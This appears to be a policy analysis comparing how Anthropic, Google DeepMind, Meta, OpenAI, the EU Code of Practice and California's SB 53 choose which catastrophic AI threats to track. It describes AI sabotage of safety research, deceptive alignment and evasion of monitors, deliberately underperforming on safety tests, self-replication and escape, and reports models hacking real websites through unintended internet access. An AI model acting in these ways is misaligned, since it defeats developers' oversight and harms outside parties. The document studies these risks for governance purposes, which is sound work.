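The changelog describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite of our RSP" and links to a separate explanation. Williams and Freund (2026) compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They found that the new policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or any reference to cyber operations, and does not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

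| Threat | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Partly covered by the threshold for state programmes | Threshold of its own | Threshold, reworded |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold | Removed | No entry |
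| Automated research | Two thresholds | One threshold, at the higher level | Threshold, reworded |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Addressed only through the research thresholds | Threshold of its own | Threshold, renamed |
| Cyber operations | Under investigation | Removed | No entry |
| Persuasion | Left out, with a reason | No entry | No entry |

Sabotage is the threat on Anthropic's list closest to loss of control. It involves an AI system with wide access inside an AI developer or a government tampering with systems or decisions, such as by altering the results of safety research, in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. In version 3.4, the category is called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and has the same definition.

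Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covered any AI system that could significantly help, for example, an expert team with moderate resources to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Version 3.3 revised this in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now has to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The revision also lowered the required damage to a level comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The new wording therefore covers less destructive weapons, but it leaves out a model that helps an expert team only in other ways, such as by speeding up work the team could already do.

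Anthropic has had even more trouble with automated research, which it has defined or redefined in five versions since October 2024. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company gives an example to show how demanding this is. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

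Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI systems doing research made up the difference, the company would not have crossed its threshold, despite AI's large contribution. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but has kept the threat on the list throughout.

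Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026).

### From thresholds to arguments

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must explain how the harm could come about, what it found in tests, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It assesses both how much its own models add to the danger from other companies' models and how much danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. It then explains whether the benefits of its work justify the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report.

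Anthropic has kept the thresholds but promises less when a model crosses them. It promises to keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. For sabotage, it firmly promises only to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" that AI systems will not commit sabotage, which it expects to do itself but does not guarantee. Williams and Freund also point out that the company dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. That promise had always been conditional, since a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

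Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His main argument concerns a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. In May 2025 it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would not help novices build weapons. More than nine months later, after further work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

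Anthropic could be cautious in that case, but the next thresholds would have required it to protect its models against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He thought a pause by one company would do little good while the evidence was so ambiguous, and might look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund write that a company facing such consequences has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

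On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Karnofsky's supporters can say that nobody could apply it reliably any more, while a critic can say that the company removed a test as its models were about to fail it, and the timing fits both accounts.

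The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals in any model that crossed the threshold. The new policy only recommends this to the industry. The practical loss was smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already started writing such reports voluntarily. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, had found a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

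### Why the first report covers four threats

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company argues that focusing on a few threats will produce better safeguards than spreading its effort over many, and that some of those safeguards will also work against other threats. British officials make a similar case for planning around a representative set of emergencies.

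According to an appendix, Anthropic looks for threats that combine high damage with high likelihood. Sometimes it roughly estimates expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, and sometimes it reasons informally. AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies already pose. Anthropic compares each scenario with history too, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

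Anthropic also considers other factors, including whether a threat would give little early warning. The company sees more reason to concentrate on preventing threats that would. This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's measurability test, under which a lack of early warning can keep a threat off the list.

This approach and the way Anthropic counts harm both make it easier to include sabotage. The company gives priority to versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 2%, sabotage that raised it to 3% would add half as much expected harm as the original danger, even if the sabotage itself killed nobody. Anthropic can therefore include a threat whose main effect is to make other threats worse, which is difficult under OpenAI's rules.

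The report lists eight ways sabotage could happen. In one, a model copies itself out of the company's control and operates on its own. Anthropic had demoted autonomous replication in 2024 but included it again here as one route to a larger threat, without a threshold of its own.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
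| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not treat uncertainty as a reason to dismiss a threat. It gave its highest rating to novel weapons, the threat it called "inherently uncertain".

According to the report, Anthropic considers the risks outside the four categories important and handles them elsewhere. Examples include child safety, self-harm, political bias, the effects of AI on jobs, and cyber attacks, which Anthropic's threat intelligence researchers monitor. The report shows why sabotage is included, but Anthropic does not apply its criteria to any of the excluded risks, so readers cannot tell why it left out cyber attacks.

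### The August report

The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's models as of 15 July. These include Model 2, which was more capable than any model Anthropic had released and which the company had no plans to release. Like the February report, it addresses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that it is "odd, even now" to leave out cyber risks. He understands the argument that cyber attacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

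Anthropic's misalignment category seems to have narrowed. In February it included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks this is the wrong lesson to draw from OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, where he saw mostly incidental damage, including to OpenAI's own training process. A model that accidentally ruins safety research may do as much harm as deliberate sabotage would.

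Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised it because of uncertainty. Mowshowitz notes that in one such evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

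The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, though it was still no higher than "low". According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The post also gives a "low" rating for automated research, which Anthropic said it held with less confidence than before. Anthropic kept assessing this threat even though its best tests had stopped working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

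Anthropic's case on misalignment also rests on a claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which Mowshowitz disputes. He argues that if a company names eight pathways and builds defences against them, its success against those eight is little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. The eight would be a good test only if the company had not prepared for them specifically. This objection would apply to any list of threats, but it matters more for advanced AI because a capable system might find a pathway that nobody listed.

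### Uncertain threats and the company's discretion

For threats already on Anthropic's list, an argued report is a better way to handle uncertainty than a threshold. A model has either crossed a threshold or not, so a company with ambiguous evidence must pick one answer, knowing the consequences of each. In a report, it can call a risk low but very uncertain, or raise a rating because it trusts its own arguments less, and Anthropic has done both. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of Risk Reports, now thinks he was wrong, because the company disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

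Anthropic's risk assessments now place fewer obligations on it than before. In May 2025, it had to strengthen its safeguards because it could not rule out a danger. It had no comparable duty when it raised its misalignment rating in August 2026. Even if Anthropic found that the risk across the industry was high, it could continue by arguing that its own models added little to that risk. It would first have to publish a fuller analysis and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The policy does commit Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

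In an earlier review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic has so far made good decisions about which models to release. But if he is right about how companies behave, protection depends on their judgement at the time, which the original policy was meant to constrain.

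Anthropic has gained the most discretion in choosing which threats to include. It argues at length about how large each listed risk is, but it draws up the list first and is not required to explain omissions. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as under investigation and explained why persuasion was missing. Version 3 has no list of threats under investigation, so a threat is either a priority or absent. Cyber incidents can still affect the misalignment rating when a model causes them by itself, but an attack on a hospital by criminals using Claude would not fit that category.

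Publishing the arguments helps outsiders find gaps that a list of thresholds would not reveal. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examined how AI developers treat misalignment that spreads while a model is in use. Redwood praised Anthropic for analysing this danger in its report on the model Mythos, but found no sign of it in the later sections where the company reached its overall verdict.

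Outside reviewers are a more formal check. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund worried that without outside review the company would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic went further than its policy requires by letting METR, which evaluates AI models, review two sections of the August report.

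The terms of METR's reviews have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the reviewers had extensive access to private data and the right to disclose any redactions. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

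That disagreement shows that a reviewer can challenge how Anthropic judges a threat on its list. Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on the evidence, the reasoning, the redactions and ways to reduce the risks it has identified, but not on whether it has identified the right ones.

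## The lists of Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

When nobody outside a company checks whether it has chosen the right threats, readers can still make a rough comparison with its rivals' lists. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Meta listed only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons in 2025, and added loss of control a year later. These companies could read much the same research, so their lists probably differ more because of their tests for including a threat, and how they applied them, than because of what they knew.

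### How Google DeepMind sets a threshold

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. To set a level, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the level, so the company has time to respond before its next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must approve a safety case before releasing it, which is a reasoned argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

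According to its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind chose areas where early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise. Unlike OpenAI, it has not published a set of tests that a threat must pass to be included. The framework gives no figures for likelihood or severity and does not require a mature way to measure a threat, so it can include threats that researchers have only begun to study.

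The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company listed these risks even though its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2024) called them "beyond the reach of present-day models". A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. The company dropped that level nine months later, explaining in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) that a new section on misalignment covered most of the danger and that misuse of this ability would not require extra safeguards at release.

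| Version | Harmful manipulation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No entry | Possible future addition |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | No entry | Exploratory section with two levels |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Exploratory critical level | Two levels, "illustrative only" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same level, with stronger security | One tracked level, with regular risk assessments |

Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

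### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

A model reaches the manipulation level if, in its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company does not say which situations count as high-stakes. Its definition covers a model's effect on the people who talk to it, whereas OpenAI's old persuasion scale also rated the articles and posts a model could write.

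Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on Google DeepMind's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Neither explanation cites an actual case of severe harm or an estimate of its probability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent".

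OpenAI could have described the evidence the same way when it dropped persuasion. The two companies differed more over how to treat harms that develop slowly. Under OpenAI's tests, slowness counts against listing a threat. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other threats, and thinks society could defend itself, but it uses these points only to argue against very costly security for the model. A slow threat can therefore stay on Google DeepMind's list with lighter requirements.

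The company warns that the manipulation level is exploratory and may change substantially. It still comes with nearly the same duties as the levels for weapons and cyber attacks, unlike OpenAI's newer entry on manipulation. These duties include tests, recommended security and a safety case before release.

Google DeepMind has since used the level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which devotes about 11 pages to assessing the model against it, compared with about five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for cyber attacks. This length shows that a developer can find a good deal to test before release, though it is little guide to the quality of the tests. Results from volunteers may still not predict what happens when someone uses the model on a whole electorate.

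### Misalignment: from "exploratory" to tracked

In version 1.0 of its AI safety framework, Google DeepMind mentioned misaligned AI only as something it might add later. Version 2.0 had a section on "deceptive alignment", which the company defined as the risk of AI systems deliberately undermining human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) called this a theoretical problem. Google DeepMind explicitly took no position on how likely it was, but wanted to prepare for the possibility. Congress took a similar approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

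The section had two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. An automated monitor would then check the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model would reach the higher level if the company could not rule out the danger even with this monitoring. The company had no countermeasure for the higher level and said it was researching one.

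With this kind of wording, a model reaches the level once testers can no longer show that it couldn't escape control. This avoids part of the measurement problem, because they don't have to show that it would escape. But when a model reaches the level then depends on how much proof the company demands of itself.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind strengthened one part of its approach to misalignment and weakened another. It began to require a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, partly because such models might act in ways nobody had directed. But it now described the two deception levels as illustrative and set no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. It also called monitoring "one possible mitigation", whereas in February it had called it "an effective mitigation". Version 3.0 classed both misalignment and manipulation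 as exploratory, but that status carried nearly a full set of duties for manipulation and very few for misalignment.

Version 3.1 turned the lower level into a tracked capability level, a new kind of threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe". Its definition hardly changed, but a model that reaches it now needs periodic risk assessments covering risky uses inside Google as well as public release. The company promises to add safeguards if the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable. The company did not cite a new finding as the reason for the change. A note added to the post by Flynn and colleagues says only that tracked levels are meant to help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

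The framework no longer includes the higher level. The remaining critical levels in this area cover only a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research, so a model that could reliably fool its monitors but was mediocre at research would reach only the tracked level. OpenAI published a similar level a month later, as the third tier of its loss-of-control category.

In a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed tracked levels but called the definition of this one "notably vague" and could not tell which tests the company would use to apply it. The reviewer also thought Google DeepMind could better justify its choice of levels in general.

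### Meta's four tests

Meta published explicit tests for which risks to include two months before OpenAI did. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adapted these tests and added a fifth, that the risk be measurable.

Meta's test for plausibility already included a form of measurability. It required a causal pathway to the catastrophe and at least one scenario along that pathway that testers could simulate. A danger that nobody knew how to simulate would therefore count as implausible, even if every expert thought it likely. OpenAI's version is clearer because it separates plausibility from measurability.

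Meta's first framework listed three cyber outcomes and three involving chemical or biological weapons. The cyber outcomes were automated break-ins to well-protected company networks, automated discovery and use of serious unknown software flaws, and widespread economic damage from scams. The weapons outcomes ranged from novices making known weapons to experts developing new biological ones. Meta wanted to concentrate on these urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. It mentioned automated AI research and deception only as abilities that could make a model more dangerous or its test results less reliable.

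Meta's list includes scams, although their harm is hard to describe as either instantaneous or irremediable. Criminals usually take money from many victims over weeks or months, and banks can sometimes recover it. Meta did not explain how scams met its tests or say which threats it had considered and rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the tests more strictly to other gradual harms.

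Even a listed threat would rarely have triggered Meta's strictest response. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model might not have reached the threshold.

### How loss of control passed in 2026

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented as broader and more rigorous. Meta kept the four tests but made a useful correction to the one for whether a harm is net new. In 2025 a harm was net new if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources", so fewer harms would have qualified as AI models became existing tools. Meta now compares against what people could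 do without general-purpose AI.

Meta also lowered its threshold for calling a model dangerous, from uniquely enabling a threat scenario to contributing substantially to one. It changed the response to a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", although the 2025 text already allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards.

The most important addition was loss of control, which Meta made fit its tests by changing what it counts as the outcome. Its staff looked for safeguards whose failure is common to many routes to catastrophe, rather than trying to list the catastrophes an uncontrolled system might cause, many of which they thought nobody could reasonably foresee. The two safeguards they chose were developers' ability to evaluate a model's safety before release and their ability to monitor it in operation.

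Testers can examine both. For example, they might check whether a model can deliberately perform differently on a safety test, or carry out a hidden side task without doing noticeably worse on its main task. A model that can do such things goes on to harder and more realistic tests. In those tests, Meta also counts a model as able to evade monitoring if testers cannot rule out that ability with reasonable confidence.

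This is a sensible way to make an unfamiliar threat measurable, and other developers could use it. But it assumes, as Meta states in a footnote, that a system which stopped performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm. In most threat models the developer has to explain that final step, which is the part RAND's researchers thought was unclear. Meta may be right, but loss of control had to meet a lower standard for a causal pathway than a biological weapon would have.

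Meta keeps a separate list of "emerging" outcomes, which it considers worth investigating but too hard to evaluate for now. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, physical attacks by machines such as drone swarms, a model's escape from containment, and a gradual loss of human oversight as people come to depend on AI and lose the skills to check it. Meta also says that gradual catastrophes may fail its tests. Gradual loss of oversight could still pass eventually if people could not reverse it, because slow harms with no remedy meet the timing test.

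### Which threats the developers share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Its latest edition is out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced the versions it covers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour in its members' "domain of consensus", according to Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The current lists of the four developers with the best-documented choices show somewhat less agreement. In the table, "threshold" means that a company has set a level at which it has committed to some response. The Anthropic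 column covers its Responsible Scaling Policy but not its separate framework for regulators.

| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control |
| AI systems that evade or sabotage oversight | Exploratory tiers | Threshold | Tracked level | Threshold |
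| Cyber attacks | Threshold | No entry | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category; also on its list for regulators | No entry | Threshold | Emerging |
| Harmful manipulation | On its list for regulators, without tiers | No entry | Exploratory threshold | No entry |
| Autonomous replication | Research category | One route to sabotage | No separate entry | Emerging |
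| Gradual loss of human oversight | No entry | No entry | No entry | Emerging |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

All four lists cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research and some form of evasion or sabotage by AI systems. In early 2025, Meta's list did not include either of the last two. Only Anthropic's list omits cyber attacks, even though they are among the easiest threats to test.

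Companies have reached different decisions about nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind groups them with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks mainly because of secrecy, while Meta argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the materials, and that a model can't help much with that.

Even companies that list the same threat may tolerate different amounts of it. METR (2025) noted in an earlier edition of its survey that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

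Gradual loss of human influence is almost absent from the developers' lists, although Chin treats it as a catastrophic risk distinct from a sudden loss of control and maps a separate pathway to it. A developer that tests one model at a time would struggle to detect it, because the harm would come from millions of individual decisions to rely on AI, most of them reasonable.

None of the four has an entry for a small group that uses AI to seize power. The closest is Google DeepMind's warning that someone with enough computing power and a model that fully automates AI research could quickly build far more powerful systems. The company's main answer is to protect the model from theft. It also considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders who might misuse models for weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation. These measures would do little if the people seizing power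 ran the company or had its leaders' permission.

A seizure of power is hard to fit to these companies' tests because it could happen without many deaths, and its success would depend on soldiers, courts and officials as much as on the model. Developers may also be the group best placed to misuse an advanced model, since they control it, but no public evidence shows that this is why they left this threat off their lists.

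### Shared evidence or copying?

Some of the agreement clearly comes from borrowing. Since 2025, Google DeepMind has cited its rivals' frameworks among the work that informed its own. Meta's 2026 test for automated research uses the phrase "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", which Google DeepMind had used seven months earlier. In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues described loss of control in nearly the same words as the European code of practice, and Meta did so in 2026, adding the word "contain".

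The companies also share advisers. For version 2.0, Google DeepMind thanked METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Safety Institute, among others. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports too. METR (2025) is a model framework that any developer can freely copy. It draws mainly on the European code and partly on METR's own survey.

Developers may share wording without having copied one another's judgement about which threats to include. Three of them demoted autonomous replication between October 2024 and April 2025, but each gave a different reason. Developers also disagree over manipulation, cyber attacks and nuclear weapons, which would be hard to explain if they simply followed one another. Chemical and biological weapons would probably be on every list even without copying, because they meet almost any standard for severity and causal pathway, and developers can measure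 how much their models help people make them.

The companies usually cite early research, expert workshops or internal threat modelling without showing what evidence led them to list one threat and reject another. Until they show it, their agreement supports a list less strongly than four independent assessments would. This matters most for threats that several of them leave out. OpenAI and Meta both tend to exclude gradual harms, but OpenAI adapted its exclusion test from Meta's, so their agreement may reflect little more than one company's judgement in February 2025.

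## Threats named in law in the European Union and California

AI developers largely chose the threats in their safety frameworks themselves. Since 2025, the European Union and California have also named threats that the makers of the most advanced models must address. Both included loss of control without first requiring anyone to show that it was likely. California's law covers "foreseeable" risks, a term courts have long used in lawsuits over accidents. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI under older laws over a break-in by AI agents, calling the break-in entirely foreseeable.

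### From six European threats to four

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks that are specific to the models' advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's wide reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

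No company can test a model against such a broad definition, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on its safety chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which included every leading model at the time. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs called the Code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

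The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in November 2024. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that participants could comment on each section, including one called "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The taxonomy had six entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had only four. Automated research had lost its separate entry, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the other four and called manipulation "harmful manipulation".

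Of the four threats in the Code, loss of control was the easiest to call speculative. RAND researchers had dismissed takeover scenarios as thought exercises in the same year that the Code's drafters started work. But the threat was already in the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention problems of control and models that copy themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Commission press release that gives "risks related to loss of control over the model" as an example of a systemic risk. Any objection that the threat is too speculative for the Code therefore applies to the Act too.

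The recitals also mention harmful bias and discrimination, so they can't explain why the drafters kept one threat and demoted the other. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that the draft made it voluntary for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that this rewrote what Parliament had agreed.

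The Act's definition may be one reason for the different treatment. Even a crude program that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, so discrimination is less clearly specific to advanced capabilities than escape from a developer's control, which requires considerable ability. Similarly, an old danger may fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be net new. This reasoning is weaker for a general-purpose model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants, because a model's reach also counts under the Act.

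### The duty to look for other risks

The final Code partly met the objection. Besides the four threats they must always assess, companies must identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says companies first compile a list of risks from the broad types in the Code's appendix. Examples there include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, discrimination and the concentration of power.

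A company can still drop most of these risks at the next step. It decides for itself whether each risk on its first list is specific to advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. It need not further assess any risk that it concludes fails one of these conditions. It can't drop loss of control or the other three named threats this way.

OpenAI's list for regulators, published ten months after the Code, contains exactly the Code's four threats. This suggests that searching more widely for other threats may add little. OpenAI may have considered others and explained their omission to the EU's AI Office, which receives companies' risk reports, but outsiders can't check its reasons.

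A company considers likelihood only after a threat is on the list. According to CSET, it must then estimate how likely and severe the risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep adding safeguards until it is. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also puts the burden of proof on the company, which will often have to use the most advanced methods available unless it can "conclusively" rule out the risk with simpler ones. A shortage of evidence about loss of control therefore means more work for the company, whereas under OpenAI's own tests the same shortage can keep a threat from being tracked.

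### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces the law to an expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The group recommended that the state start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

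*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

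The statute's definition requires both a threshold and an event, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises them as separate items, as if any one of them were enough. A model that escaped its developer's control for a day and hurt nobody would not meet the definition, and neither would a billion dollars of losses from a model's bad financial advice.

| Threat | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
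|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always assessed | Covered if a model gives expert-level help |
| Cyber attacks | Always assessed | Covered if a model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered if a model evades its developer or user |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | No separate entry | Covered if a model acts without meaningful human oversight |
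| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | No entry |
| Discrimination | Considered among risks to fundamental rights | No entry |

California treats cyber attacks almost the opposite way from Britain's register, which covers only attacks by people. California's definition includes attacks by an AI system acting on its own, but excludes an attack on a power grid in which a gang directs a model step by step. Legislators may have thought existing criminal law already covered such attacks.

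The law also excludes harm that builds up across many small incidents, because it counts only single incidents. It therefore could not cover a gradual loss of human oversight, however severe.

In August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies that signed the European Code as compliant with the state's requirements. Those companies could then have used only the Code's list of threats, which includes manipulation, instead of also working with California's definition, which omits it.

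### Foreseeable is not the same as likely

SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable", meaning a sensible person could anticipate them, and "material", meaning they are large enough to matter. It attaches no number to either word, so it sets no minimum probability. An early version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

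In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), California's Supreme Court said that a harm can be foreseeable without being more probable than not. It is enough if a reasonably thoughtful person would take the possibility into account when deciding what to do. A car had hit a telephone booth with a man inside, and he sued the companies responsible for the booth. Another car had already hit a booth at the same spot, which made it harder for the companies to argue that nobody could have expected the accident.

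Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that its agents will escape a test and do $2 billion of damage. A legal standard limited to probable harms would exclude this one. But the average loss would be $40 million a year, and a thoughtful developer would spend something to prevent it. Under the approach in *Bigbee*, the harm could well be foreseeable. Courts might read SB 53 differently, since *Bigbee* was about negligence and SB 53 is about which risks a developer must assess and disclose.

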